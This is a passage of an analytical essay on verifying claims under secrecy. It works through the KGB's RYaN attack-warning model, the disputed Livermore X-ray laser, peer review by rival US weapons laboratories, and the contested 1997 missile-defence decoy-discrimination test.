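Peacetime reports have increased fifteenfold although nothing in Britain has changed, so each one is now very weak evidence of an attack. If the chance of an attack in any fortnight is 1 in 10,000, a report from the selective officer raises it to about 1 in 1,000, while one from the eager officer raises it only to about 1 in 9,500. Asking more embassies hardly helps, because ten independent reports from eager officers would multiply the odds by only about 1.7. Analysts who still gave each report its old weight would multiply the odds by ten billion.

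The KGB could have filled in the peacetime column over time by counting. The other column required data from fortnights that ended in an American attack, and there had never been one. The 60 and the 95 are made up for this example, and the KGB would have had to make them up too.

The danger threshold of 40 was also hard to test. As far as outsiders know, the score never fell below 40 and no attack came, but a threshold of 30 or 10 would have fit that record equally well. If the score had fallen below 40 without an attack, believers could have said that Soviet vigilance had deterred the Americans.

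The services could measure how many of the signs on the list they covered. In 1986 Wolf's service reported covering 226 of the 292, or 77 percent. An agency can raise that figure every year without learning whether the signs predict an attack.

Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the East Germans in August 1984 that about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always ready to fire, so an attack might come without many of the expected signs. He also warned that the large number of signs could be misleading, and wanted to keep only those an attacker could not avoid giving. A shorter list would probably have caused fewer false alarms, but choosing what to keep still meant guessing about an event nobody had seen.

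False alarms were easier to observe. In their monthly report for November 1987, KGB officers wrote that NATO activity had touched on basically every sign of a sudden attack. The following month, the superpowers signed a treaty to scrap their intermediate-range missiles. The officers were not alarmed, and expected activity to fall in December because the annual exercises were ending. They had apparently learned to discount their own list of signs. This habit can be dangerous, and Israeli military intelligence discounted warning signs before the attack of 7 October 2023.

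### How frightened Moscow was

Historians disagree about how much Soviet leaders feared an attack. The argument centres on Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons from 7 to 11 November 1983. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and most flights stopped for a week, probably to keep aircraft available for combat. Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, recommended not raising American readiness in response. The board called his recommendation fortunate but ill-informed, since nobody had told him what the alert might mean.

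In two joint estimates in May and August 1984, American intelligence agencies said they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". They had seen no military preparations across the Soviet armed forces as a whole, and Moscow had an obvious motive for talking about war because it wanted to turn Western Europeans against new American missiles.

The advisory board thought the analysts were far too confident in these estimates. The analysts had admitted that they knew little about how the Kremlin made decisions, and they had assumed that Soviet units they had no information about had not increased their readiness. The KGB, by contrast, had treated scraps of information as signs of danger.

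The board wanted analysts to list each plausible explanation and judge how likely it was and how much harm would follow if they wrongly rejected it. The probabilities would be guesses, but for an event without precedent this is still better than a single verdict. A small chance of a Soviet pre-emptive strike could justify more careful exercises even if the analysts thought Moscow was bluffing.

Washington also had trouble with dissent and secrecy. The national intelligence officer for warning objected to the tone of the August draft, but procedure did not allow the officer to comment in the estimate itself. In 1988 the agencies accepted that high-level political fear was behind RYaN, but they put this in an annex that even fewer people could read than the restricted estimate it belonged to. A more widely read estimate that December repeated the old doubts.

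The board acknowledged that some of the odd Soviet actions had harmless explanations when taken one at a time, but it read them together as a pattern. This was a weakness in its argument, because KGB analysts could have defended their interest in the White House car park in the same way. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, had also concluded in the CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) that "The War Scare Was for Real". But after reading the Stasi files, he wrote that the stark tone of the KGB cables and of Gordievsky's accounts had mesmerized most commentators, himself above all. In May 1981, the month he launched RYaN, Andropov privately told the head of the Stasi that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war", though he added that he might be wrong.

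In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles (2020) argues that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" during Able Archer and that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly. The Stasi files support him on the first point. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Project RYaN* includes an East German report, dated the day the exercise began, in which the KGB's head of foreign intelligence said there were no central decisions on RYaN yet. According to Wolf, the KGB did not set up a division to run RYaN until July 1984.

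The warning system was unfinished, but the KGB's London office had been receiving orders and sending reports since at least early 1983, and even an unfinished system could have frightened people. The National Security Archive's suggestion that the Soviets were both "huffing and puffing" and genuinely afraid fits the evidence best. Soviet leaders seem to have feared that the balance of power was turning against them, and some Soviet forces prepared for a possible attack in November 1983, but there is little evidence that the Politburo expected one then.

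### What the leaders did with the score

The Politburo reportedly received the model's results once a month. The board suspected that a single number appealed to Politburo members because almost all the top leaders had trained as engineers, but it admitted that it did not know how much the model influenced them. It found no sign that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the score or that anyone had tied the score to military plans.

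A more alarming sentence in the board's report states that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. Officials removed the words that introduce it, so outsiders cannot tell who made the claim or how that person could have known.

The computer's location is uncertain. Gordievsky said the Ministry of Defence, not the KGB, had a large computer model of the balance of forces. Fischer found no evidence in the East German files that anyone had given the 292 warning signs numerical weights or decided how many of them would indicate an attack. Researchers have no RYaN report from November 1983 to compare with the later ones.

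The board thought that the fear faded in late 1984 mainly because the attack that Soviet leaders had expected for more than two years had not come. If so, the leaders gave more weight to the absence of an attack than to the model's score, which was only five points above the danger line. RYaN officers were still compiling monthly reports in April 1989. Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, dismissed these reports as "window dressing" that regularly gave assurances that one country or another did not intend to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days.

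## The US nuclear weapons laboratories: a disputed laser and review by rivals

KGB analysts could never test their model, because the attack they were watching for did not come. American nuclear weapons designers could check their predictions until 1992 by exploding devices under the Nevada desert. Two laboratories competed to design the weapons: Los Alamos, which had built the wartime bombs, and Lawrence Livermore in California, which Edward Teller helped found in 1952. A third, Sandia, engineered the parts around the nuclear explosive.

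Tests depend on their instruments, though, and in the 1980s Livermore's scientists misread theirs for well over a year. During that time, Teller wrote to senior officials about a weapon that might destroy all the Soviet Union's land-based missiles at once.

### A laser powered by a bomb

The weapon, called Excalibur, was a nuclear bomb surrounded by thin rods. When the bomb exploded in space, its X-rays would energize the atoms in each rod. The rod would then emit a concentrated X-ray beam for a few billionths of a second before the blast destroyed it. Hecht's *The History of the X-ray Laser* describes a version that leaked to a trade magazine in February 1981. It had about 50 rods, each 1 to 2.5 metres long and aimed at a different missile hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. Hecht asks how anyone could keep the rods pointed at 50 moving targets while the bomb's explosives went off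 beside them.

Livermore's physicists used computer models to predict what each design would do. The first test, in 1978, produced no data because equipment failed. In November 1980 two designs seemed to work. The sensors failed again in a test on 26 March 1983, three days after President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles. A test on 16 December 1983 gave the laboratory its second set of usable readings in five years.

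### Teller's letters and Woodruff's corrections

Six days later Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, claiming that three measurements from the test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Much of what outsiders know about this letter and the ones that followed comes from GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), the unclassified version of a secret briefing for Congressman George Brown.

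Roy Woodruff, the associate director in charge of nuclear design, thought both claims were premature. In a draft correction dated 28 December, he changed the first phrase to "solid qualitative agreement". He added that many physics questions remained and that nobody had established a military use for the laser. Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that Woodruff not send the correction. Batzel told GAO that Keyworth was a physicist, had already heard briefings on the laser and knew that Teller was a "technical optimist".

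Livermore's scientists called agreement "quantitative" when results came close to the prediction and "qualitative" when they came less close, but GAO found no agreed figure, such as 80 percent, that separated the two. In a memo to Keyworth and other officials on 13 January 1984, Woodruff himself wrote that two of the three measurements were in "excellent quantitative agreement with predictions". He called the third measurement's agreement "qualitative" and wrote that nobody could judge the laser's potential as a weapon without more data. In February he met Keyworth briefly to clarify Teller's letter.

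Teller and Woodruff disagreed more about what to conclude from the measurements than about the measurements themselves. Teller, a theorist, considered the scientific question answered once a bomb had produced an X-ray laser beam, and he called the remaining work engineering. Woodruff wanted experiments on how the effect scaled up before anyone assessed it as a weapon. George Miller, who later took over Woodruff's job, told GAO that the laser was still not ready for engineering in 1988.

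A year after the first letter, Teller made much larger claims about Super-Excalibur, a newer idea for a far brighter laser. On 28 December 1984 he told Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, in a letter that one module "the size of an executive desk" might shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force, if the missiles flew into its view. The same day he wrote to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, that the laboratory might achieve the concept in principle within a few years, given moderate support and considerable luck. Super-Excalibur existed mainly as calculations, and nobody had tried it in a nuclear test.

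Woodruff drafted a letter to Nitze in which he called such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely." He wrote that at current funding the laboratory would not reach even the original Excalibur's brightness before the end of the century. It could do so with about $150 million a year, but a complete weapon would then take more years and several billion dollars. Batzel again preferred that Woodruff not send the letter. He told GAO that he did not dispute the technical comments, but did not want Woodruff asking an arms negotiator for money when budget requests went through the Department of Energy. He suggested that Woodruff make his points in person.

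Woodruff spent about two hours with Nitze on 7 February 1985 and thought he had ample opportunity to state his views. He left nothing in writing, though, so Nitze had to rely on memory for Woodruff's answer to Teller's written claims. Woodruff did not write to McFarlane either, because he assumed that Batzel would object to that letter too. That April, Teller's protégé Lowell Wood briefed William Casey, the director of the CIA, on the laser. Woodruff failed to get a meeting with Casey afterwards, but he reached most of the other officials who had received copies of the briefing.

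Woodruff resigned from his post in October 1985. In a grievance he filed later, which leaked to the press, he wrote that staying on would have lent his credibility to Teller's and Wood's statements. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987), he accused Batzel of downgrading him to an entry-level analyst and ordering that he get no assignments that would give him visibility.

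The University of California, which managed both Livermore and Los Alamos for the government, assigned an official to look into the matter, and he called it "a valid difference of opinion". One of the university's employee-relations staff suggested in a memo that the university advise Woodruff to rewrite his complaint in a form so bureaucratic that it "wouldn't sell" on the television programme *60 Minutes*.

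### The reflectors' own glow

Teller and Woodruff were arguing about readings that may have been wrong. Livermore's instruments measured the beam indirectly, by recording how brightly a set of beryllium reflectors shone when the beam struck them. But the reflectors also glowed from the heat of the explosion, and oxygen in the beryllium added to this glow. The instruments recorded the glow together with the light produced by the beam.

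Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 units of a reading of 100 came from the laser and 90 from the reflectors. A physicist who attributed the whole reading to the laser would overestimate the beam tenfold. Repeating the test with the same reflectors would give the same wrong answer, which would look like confirmation. To separate the two sources, someone had to measure the reflectors' glow on its own or use reflectors made of a different material.

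George Maenchen, a Livermore scientist, pointed this out in a memo soon after the December 1983 test and noted that nobody had done the calibration. In August 1984, Los Alamos put an X-ray laser into one of its own underground tests. Its scientists measured the output by other methods and found little or no sign of a beam. Paul Robinson of Los Alamos wrote to Miller that his laboratory doubted anyone had demonstrated an X-ray laser, and that Livermore's managers were losing credibility by failing to stand up to Teller and Wood.

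Livermore tested the laser again on 23 March 1985, and some of its researchers thought the beam had become enormously brighter. When Los Alamos physicists reviewed the results, they noticed the fault Maenchen had described. They added a calibration to a test they were already running, and the calibration confirmed that the error was as bad as he had suggested.

GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) found that Livermore presented results to the SDI office in June 1985 and returned in July with revised data. GAO confirmed that past calculations of the laser's power had been inaccurate. It agreed with the Department of Energy that the instruments had no "design flaw", but wrote that it could not explain why in an unclassified document, so the public cannot check that conclusion. None of the critics GAO interviewed disputed that the tests had produced some laser light, which is hard to reconcile with Robinson's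 letter.

Los Alamos suggested that Livermore design a new sensor for its next test, called Goldstone. Livermore refused because this would take about six months and hurt the programme politically. According to the Los Angeles Times' *30 Members of Congress Urge Delay of 'Star Wars' Laser Test*, members of Congress also asked the Secretary of Defense to postpone the $30 million test until the technical problems had been corrected.

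The Pentagon went ahead with the test on 28 December 1985. Livermore used hydrogen gas as the reflector this time, and Hecht reports that the beam was less bright than the scientists had thought. The critics had wanted to postpone the test, and waiting might have produced better data, but the result largely supported their criticism. Efforts to focus the beam also failed, and the laser never became a weapon.

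### What GAO found in Teller's favour

GAO's 1988 investigation did not vindicate Woodruff. GAO found that most of the statements he objected to closely resembled what Livermore's managers had told Washington through official channels.

Woodruff had attended presentations in 1982 and 1983 at which the laser's programme leader gave target dates for Excalibur within the period Teller later named. In 1984, staff from all three weapons laboratories prepared a similarly optimistic plan. All these dates depended on budgets the programme never received. Weeks before Wood told the CIA how many separately aimed beams the laser might have, Miller had given the Department of Energy a similar number. Wood's claims about the energy the laser had produced matched what Livermore believed before it corrected the test results.

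Woodruff himself began to mention Super-Excalibur's brightness goal soon after Teller's letters, including in a presentation to senators in February 1985. That month he wrote to the Department of Energy that the physics might prove difficult. In a blunter earlier draft, which he circulated only inside Livermore, he wrote that it was "much too early to sell this as anything more than a concept".

But GAO did not try to decide who was right. It took the laboratory's official statements as its standard without checking them further, so it could show that Teller's statements agreed with the laboratory's but not that they were correct. It found no official estimate of when Livermore might achieve Super-Excalibur, and did not search the records for support for the claim about the desk-sized module. When a congressional committee asked Batzel about that claim in 1986, he testified that no data supported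 it. He later told GAO that no data refuted it either, but a lack of refuting data is weak support for a claim about a weapon nobody had built.

GAO also asked Livermore scientists who knew the programme. They disagreed about the first letter. Most of those who gave an opinion on Super-Excalibur thought it was conceivable or "not impossible" that it could be achieved within a few years. This only weakly supports Teller, since Woodruff had also granted that the weapon was not impossible.

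The Department of Energy had already commissioned two investigations, one from John Foster, a former director of Livermore, and one from George Dacey, a former president of Sandia. They concluded that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had presented their views as individuals, although Teller wrote to Keyworth on the laboratory's letterhead. The officials who received the claims told Foster that they did not feel misled. That is not very reassuring, because people who have seen only one side's figures cannot easily tell whether they have been misled. Dacey thought Batzel had acted within his authority, but conceded that documenting Woodruff's views more fully would have left a more complete record.

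Congressman Pete Stark later demanded that GAO retract its report. GAO refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989). It conceded that some of the scientists might have since changed their minds, but stood by its account of what they had said.

Batzel said he held back the letters to protect his right to speak for the laboratory and the normal route for budget requests, as the head of a car company might. Neither reason involved classification. Secrecy mattered more once the claims became public. In 1985 Wood wrote to the *Wall Street Journal* that Livermore's free-electron laser, another SDI project and one he did not work on, had recently exceeded 1,000 megawatts of peak power. The Los Angeles Times article *Spate of Highly Publicized Tests* reported that several informed people considered his figures exaggerated but said classification rules prevented them from supplying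 the right ones. Andrew Sessler, a physicist on the project, complained to Batzel that security restrictions had kept his team from publishing or discussing its results, and asked whether he could now talk freely.

Visiting Livermore just after GAO's report appeared, Energy Secretary John Herrington said that such disputes should be "fought out inside the lab" and that opponents of SDI were using Woodruff. He added, "I put my money on Dr. Teller," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. By then Livermore had a new director, who had put Woodruff in charge of work on verifying arms treaties. In 1990 Woodruff took a job at Los Alamos. He could stay in his profession after leaving Livermore because the government had a second weapons laboratory.

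### A rival with the same clearance

Los Alamos physicists could find Livermore's mistake because they had the clearances, the expertise and nuclear tests of their own. The government had encouraged the rivalry for decades. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describes formal competitions during the Cold War in which Los Alamos and Livermore proposed rival warheads, each with support from a separate branch of Sandia. A planning provision in the U.S. Code also requires the government to set out how each laboratory will get "full and complete access to all weapons data" for peer review. Copying this arrangement for secret AI work would require a second developer with similar access.

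A rival laboratory can also gain from finding fault. GAO reported that in fiscal year 1986 the SDI office provided $38 million for the weapons laboratories, of which $20 million went to Livermore for the X-ray laser. Los Alamos was promoting missile defence projects too, so its low opinion of Livermore's managers should be treated with some suspicion. There is much less reason to doubt its calibration, because other physicists with access could check it.

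Sandia provided a different kind of check because its engineers could judge a weapon's safety without defending a nuclear design of their own. They designed the parts that arm and fire a weapon, and the devices meant to keep it from going off in a fire or a plane crash. In 1974 a Sandia vice president, Glenn Fowler, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission warning that some older bombs carried by aircraft might not stay safe in an accident. He urged it to refit or retire them. Unlike Woodruff, Fowler was able to send his letter, but much of the refitting and retirement still took more than a decade because the military had other priorities.

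In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists to review the safety of the whole stockpile. Sidney Drell of Stanford, a critic of SDI, chaired the panel. The other members were Foster, who had investigated Woodruff's complaint, and Charles Townes, one of the inventors of the laser. The panel could see secret data and reported to Congress instead of to the laboratories.

The Drell panel found that new three-dimensional computer calculations showed a greater risk of accidental nuclear detonation for some warheads than their designers had believed. It also questioned the design of the Navy's Trident II missile. Its warheads sat around a rocket motor whose propellant could detonate, and they contained a conventional explosive that was easier to set off by accident than a heavier alternative. The designers had accepted this partly to save weight and gain range. The panel wanted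 safety to count for more in such choices.

### One year's assessment

After the last American nuclear test, in September 1992, the laboratories had to vouch for ageing weapons that they could no longer explode. President Clinton ordered a yearly assessment in 1995, and Congress later made it law. The U.S. Code's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress* sets out these steps:

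1. The heads of the three laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command, which controls the nuclear forces, assess each type of weapon in the stockpile. Each of them covers the aspects they are responsible for, such as safety, reliability or military effectiveness.
2. The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that oversees the laboratories, may appoint a "dual validation team" for a warhead. Its members come from the design laboratory that is not in charge of that warhead. They get all the data from past tests and do their own calculations and experiments.
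3. Each laboratory head must appoint a red team that includes experts from both of the other laboratories. The team challenges the assessment and any dual validation work, then gives its findings to that laboratory head.
4. By 1 December the laboratory heads and the commander send written reports to the Secretary of Energy or Defense and to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates the two departments. They must state whether any problem requires an underground nuclear test and, if so, why nothing else would resolve it. Each laboratory head includes a concise summary of the red team's findings and discusses them.
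5. By 1 February the two secretaries send every report to the president "without change". They may attach comments and their own conclusions.
6. By 15 March the president forwards everything to Congress. If that does not happen, the officials who wrote the reports must brief the congressional defence committees by 30 March.

The president therefore receives exactly what the laboratory heads wrote, even if a cabinet secretary dislikes it. The red team's findings have no such guarantee. The team reports to the laboratory head whose work it has criticized, and everyone higher up may see only that head's summary. The law covers weapons in the stockpile, so it would not have applied to the X-ray laser. A similar rule for research would have ensured that Reagan received Batzel's views unaltered, but Woodruff would still have had to go through Batzel.

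The red team's best protection is probably that it includes experts from the other two laboratories. They know what they wrote, and if a summary left out something serious, they could tell their own directors, who also report to the president. The public cannot tell how often this happens because the reports to the president and Congress are entirely classified.

### When the rivals share a blind spot

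Los Alamos settled the argument over Livermore's reflectors with another nuclear explosion. Neither laboratory has been able to conduct a nuclear test since 1992. The National Academies committee called such a test "in some sense the ultimate 'peer review'" of a design, and wrote that the end of testing made the laboratories rely much more on expert review, both within each laboratory and between them.

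Two teams can do separate calculations and still depend on the same old test records. Suppose each team would miss 10 of every 100 faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will have only about one missed fault in common. But if neither team can detect five of the faults because no past test revealed them, they will have at least five in common, and a third team using the same records would miss those five too. The law partly addresses this by requiring the officials to report anything that limits their ability to assess a weapon accurately, but they can report only the limits they know about.

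All three laboratories also depend on the Department of Energy for most of their money. A director who declared that a weapon needed a nuclear test would start a political crisis and might embarrass every laboratory that had previously vouched for the weapon. This could discourage directors from reporting problems, although they could also be tempted to say a test is needed, since a return to testing would bring the laboratories work. Each director must state in writing every year whether a test is needed, which at least makes the question harder to avoid.

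Few people are qualified to do this kind of review. Foster directed Livermore in the 1960s, investigated its conduct in 1987 and judged the safety of its weapons in 1990. He had spent much of his career among the people he was reviewing, though that doesn't mean he judged unfairly. Outsiders can help if the government gives them security clearances. In the 1980s the American Physical Society, the main US association of physicists, assembled a panel with access to secret SDI data. The panel concluded that many of the physical concepts behind the X-ray laser still needed validation. It took almost a year to form and eighteen months to write its report, and officials then took about seven more months to clear a public version.

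The supply of experienced designers also depends on people having designs to work on. Tabirian (2016), in *Committee*, reports that the National Academies committee judged design competition inadequate to maintain the laboratories' design and production skills. A reviewer who has never had to defend a design against a rival's may be less able to find a design's flaws.

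## Missile defence software for telling warheads from decoys

In 1998 the Pentagon asked five scientists, two of them from Livermore, to settle an argument about missile defence software. They had to work from data that the software's makers had already processed, whereas Los Alamos physicists could settle a similar argument over Livermore's X-ray laser because they made their own measurements.

### Picking out the warhead

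In the 1990s the United States was developing interceptors that would destroy a nuclear warhead in space by colliding with it. A missile can release balloons and other decoys along with its warhead, and they all travel together because there is no air to slow the lighter objects. The interceptor's final stage, the kill vehicle, has only tens of seconds to pick out the warhead.

At long range, the kill vehicle's infrared sensor detects each object as little more than a point of light. Warmer objects look brighter, and an object's brightness fluctuates as it spins or tumbles. Rockwell, one of the companies competing to build the kill vehicle, hired TRW to write software to pick out the warhead from these signals. Boeing took over that part of Rockwell in December 1996.

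TRW's software worked in three steps:

1. It extracted features from each object's signal. The public accounts don't list them, but average brightness and the speed of the fluctuations are the kind of thing that could serve.
2. It compared these features with reference data, which were predictions of how each object should look at that moment in the flight.
3. It ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead.

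TRW's engineers produced the reference data by running simulations. The simulations required them to know which objects would be present, how each would move and from what angle the sensor would see it. The software could recognize a warhead only if the warhead behaved roughly as the engineers had predicted.

TRW also planned to add a component, the Extended Kalman Filter Feature Extractor, to get more information out of noisy signals. Nira Schwartz, a senior engineer whom TRW hired in September 1995, helped evaluate it. In February 1996 she told the company that the filter could not extract the features of various objects an enemy might use, and demanded that TRW inform Rockwell and the Pentagon. TRW fired her in March. In April she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a contractor for defrauding the government and keep part of any money recovered. Most of what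 the public knows about the case comes from GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), which reviews her allegations, and a companion GAO report on allegations by a later critic, Theodore Postol.

TRW dropped the filter that October, saying that the onboard computer was too small to run it and that the basic software would be adequate without it. Nichols Research, a contractor that helped the Pentagon's project office monitor the work, tested its own version of the filter and found it unlikely to help. Nichols had built that version from scattered documents because the project office was limiting contact with the competing companies to protect their commercial secrets. In 1998, after the competition ended, Nichols talked to TRW's engineers and learned that its design differed from theirs. A corrected version performed well against simple targets.

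By then Schwartz had widened her lawsuit to allege that TRW had also misled the Pentagon about the basic software and how it had performed in a flight test.

### The flight test of June 1997

On 24 June 1997, in Integrated Flight Test 1A (IFT-1A), a rocket carried Boeing's sensor past a mock warhead and eight decoys (five balloons and three lightweight replicas). The sensor only observed the objects and sent its readings to the ground, where TRW later ran the software on them. Unlike the KGB, the testers could check the software's answers, because they knew which object was the mock warhead.

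The detectors in an infrared sensor have to be very cold, because warm ones add noise to the signal. An obstruction in the flow of cooling gas left these detectors 20 to 30 percent warmer than intended. The power supply added more noise, and the sensor reported nonexistent objects more than 200 times as often as Boeing's requirement allowed. Boeing had not calibrated the sensor for such temperatures. It tried to correct the readings by having the sensor measure a star of known brightness, but the correction worked in only one of two infrared bands.

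Boeing and the project office had known about the cooling and power supply problems before the launch, and Boeing had already decided not to judge the sensor by most of its requirements. GAO hired experts from Utah State University, who found that the extra heat had shortened the sensor's range by about 7 percent but not ruined it. The experts did not study whether the readings were still accurate enough to tell a warhead from a decoy.

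### What the contractors reported

Boeing and TRW described the test in writing four times between August 1997 and April 1998:

| Date | Main points |
|---|---|
| 13 August 1997 | The test met its main aims, and the software picked out the mock warhead. |
| 22 August 1997 | The sensor's performance was "excellent", although it had cooled poorly, its power supply was noisy and it gave many false alarms. |
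| 11 December 1997 | The sensor detected objects less reliably than expected, the star calibration was inconsistent, and one object rose sharply in the software's ranking near the end. |
| 1 April 1998 | The August result used only about a third of the signals collected, along with the matching part of the reference data. |

When GAO asked Boeing how a sensor with these faults could be "excellent", Boeing answered that it knew of no other sensor that would have produced any useful data at such temperatures. "Excellent" had no agreed definition, and neither did Livermore's "quantitative agreement" a decade earlier.

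Most of the omitted signals came from early in the flight, when the sensor kept losing the objects as its temperature fluctuated. TRW's engineers said that these gaps would have made the software drop every object and start again. Leaving out the data is reasonable if the aim is to learn what the software can do with good signals, but an interceptor in a real attack would also have to cope with bad ones.

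The contractors also left out the last few seconds of sensor data. Schwartz alleged they did this because the software had picked a decoy. The Pentagon's reviewers said TRW had stopped when objects began to leave the sensor's view, but GAO found that the omitted data began several seconds earlier. Boeing said the images had blurred as the sensor flew past, but GAO could not confirm that every omitted signal was blurred.

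The April report covered a few of the missing seconds, during which a decoy climbed in the ranking but the mock warhead stayed first. Fox News' *GAO: 1997 Missile Defense Test Was Flawed* reported that the software had begun to identify a decoy as the warhead. GAO's text does not support this, but GAO could not rule out that it happened in the seconds still missing. TRW officials said that a newer version of the software had processed a larger set of signals in August 1997 and still chosen the mock warhead, but GAO found no such analysis in the August report.

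According to the December briefing, TRW had changed the model that generated its reference data. With the new data, the software gave the mock warhead more weight and selected it. The change may have been a legitimate correction, but TRW made it after seeing the signals it was trying to match.

Officials in the project office and at Nichols told GAO that the contractors had explained every problem to them orally in late August 1997, but neither they nor the contractors could produce any record of this. The project office told no one else in the Pentagon about the problems, because it was responsible for the contract and considered them normal for an early test, not because classification rules prevented it.

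GAO concluded that the contractors had disclosed the key results and limitations, but its lead technical analyst, Subrata Ghoshroy, disagreed. In a letter to Congressman Howard Berman, one of the members who had requested the review, Ghoshroy (2005) wrote that GAO had replaced the original question, whether the contractors had falsified or covered up data, with the easier question of whether they had disclosed it. Ghoshroy also doubted that the August conversation took place. According to the letter, only one Nichols manager recalled it, and Nichols was still complaining in a March 1998 memo of "significant differences" between the two August reports that Boeing had not explained.

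One member of the team made these accusations, after agreeing to the report before it came out. GAO's head, David Walker, stood by the report after internal reviews. But GAO said it had not rerun TRW's analysis and could not vouch for its accuracy. So the report cleared the contractors of hiding the main problems but did not establish that the software had worked.

### Reviews that used the contractors' data

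The Department of Justice relied mainly on two technical reviews to decide whether to join Schwartz's lawsuit. In the first, Nichols examined TRW's code line by line and ran it on 48 simulated attacks. The software met Boeing's requirement in 45 of them. Nichols cautioned that the simulated decoys were simpler than those in IFT-1A, and that it had given the software perfect knowledge of how the warhead and decoys would look. Nichols did not run the software on the signals from the flight.

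An investigator from the Pentagon inspector general's office doubted that Nichols could be objective about a programme it worked for, and asked for an independent panel. The programme office asked the Phase One Engineering Team, a standing group with members from government-funded research centres, to do the review. Two of the five scientists on the review came from Lincoln Laboratory, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs for the government. Two came from Livermore and one from the Aerospace Corporation.

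The team wrote its own versions of the software's main functions, but it used signals that Boeing and then TRW had processed rather than the sensor's raw readings. The signals covered the same third of the data, and the team built its reference data from 200 of TRW's 1,000 simulations. In January 1999 it reported essentially the same result as TRW. It called the software well designed but fragile, because performance could drop sharply if the real objects did not match the predictions.

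The team had shown that applying TRW's method to TRW's data gave roughly the result TRW had reported. This was a useful check for programming mistakes and misreported results, but it could not show whether the contractors had chosen or processed the signals in a way that favoured the mock warhead. GAO wrote that neither review had "definitively proved or disproved" TRW's claim. A team member replied that using the contractors' data was appropriate because Schwartz had not accused them of tampering with the raw data or using the wrong reference data.

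Officials of the National Academy of Sciences and the American Physical Society told GAO that the team's members were insiders, unlikely to be very critical of missile defence, and that a panel on a disputed subject should include critics. The programme office had wanted people who already knew the subject and could finish in a month or two, but the review took about eight months. Ghoshroy also found a letter in which TRW told the Justice Department that its software drew on concepts Lincoln Laboratory had helped develop. If so, some of the reviewers worked for an institution with a stake in the method. Los Alamos had a rival's interest in criticizing Livermore and its own instruments, but this team had no such rivalry and no independent data.

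In March 1999 the Justice Department decided not to join the lawsuit. An Army legal office had advised against joining, though its attorney on the case had read neither review. Army lawyers told GAO that fewer than one in ten such suits succeed without the department's help.

### Known targets and unknown ones

Postol, an MIT physicist and longtime critic of missile defence, read about Schwartz's case in March 2000 and analysed the test himself. On 11 May he wrote to the White House chief of staff, John Podesta. He claimed that the sensor had detected no differences that could distinguish the mock warhead from the decoys, that the simplest decoys could defeat the system, and that the programme office and its contractors had tampered with data to hide this. He also accused them of cutting the number of decoys in later tests for the same reason.

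TRW denied improperly manipulating the data and cited the two reviews. The contractors maintained that the objects showed distinguishable features, but GAO noted that nobody had independently verified this. Mike Munn, a former chief scientist for missile defence at Lockheed, told GAO that warheads and decoys probably look different in infrared, but that engineers might not be able to predict the differences. When GAO's reports came out, Missile Defense Agency spokesman Rick Lehner told the *Boston Globe* that he had heard only that the kill vehicle "did discriminate against the decoys and warhead".

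Postol's claim about the physics was probably too strong. His practical worry was better founded, since both official reviews had found that the software depended on advance knowledge of its targets. An enemy would not supply that knowledge and could disguise a warhead to look like a decoy. According to Ghoshroy, the contractors claimed in August 1997 that their technology could handle even unknown targets. The test did not support that claim, because TRW knew every object on board.

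The freedom to choose the data weakens even the narrower result. Random guessing among nine objects would find the warhead one time in nine. In a hypothetical case where an analyst can choose among three stretches of the flight and two versions of the reference data, and the six results are independent, random guessing would succeed at least once in about half of all tests. Real choices overlap, so the true figure would be lower, and GAO did not report that TRW had searched for a combination that worked. But one success on one flight is little evidence unless the testers fix the data and the scoring beforehand. One warhead is also too few to measure an error rate. The NSA later had the same problem when it tested a classifier on a handful of known couriers.

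The next planned test would have shown little about how the software handled unfamiliar targets. The Phase One team predicted that the software would succeed if everything deployed as expected, partly because the sensor had already seen the proposed targets in IFT-1A. Even some familiar objects were unpredictable, as when one balloon in IFT-1A only partly inflated and drifted out of position.

In its first three interception attempts, in 1999 and 2000, the programme used only the mock warhead and one large balloon instead of the nine objects it had planned. An outside panel had advised first proving that the interceptor could hit a simple target. That order is sensible for an engineering programme, and the panel's advice is a more innocent explanation for the change than Postol's. Raytheon, Boeing's competitor, had wanted to keep all nine objects, and one senior official objected that the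 system needed a fuller test. In its *Assessment*, written after a successful interception in July 2001, the Union of Concerned Scientists granted that such limits might be appropriate early on but concluded that the tests provided little information about how the system would perform in realistic conditions.

The programme never tried TRW's software again. Boeing became the lead contractor in 1998 and chose Raytheon's kill vehicle over its own. The Pentagon stopped funding Boeing's version in 2000.

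### How secrecy kept the dispute open

Postol had attached to his letter parts of a classified review of Schwartz's allegations. The dates suggest that the review was by the Phase One team. An investigator working on Schwartz's case had blacked out what he thought was secret and given her the pages, without sending them to the missile defence office for review, as the rules required. She passed them to Postol. Postol sent a copy of his letter to the head of the Pentagon's independent testing office (DOT&E), who forwarded it to the missile defence office. Staff there recognized the material and classified the letter, which was already on the internet.

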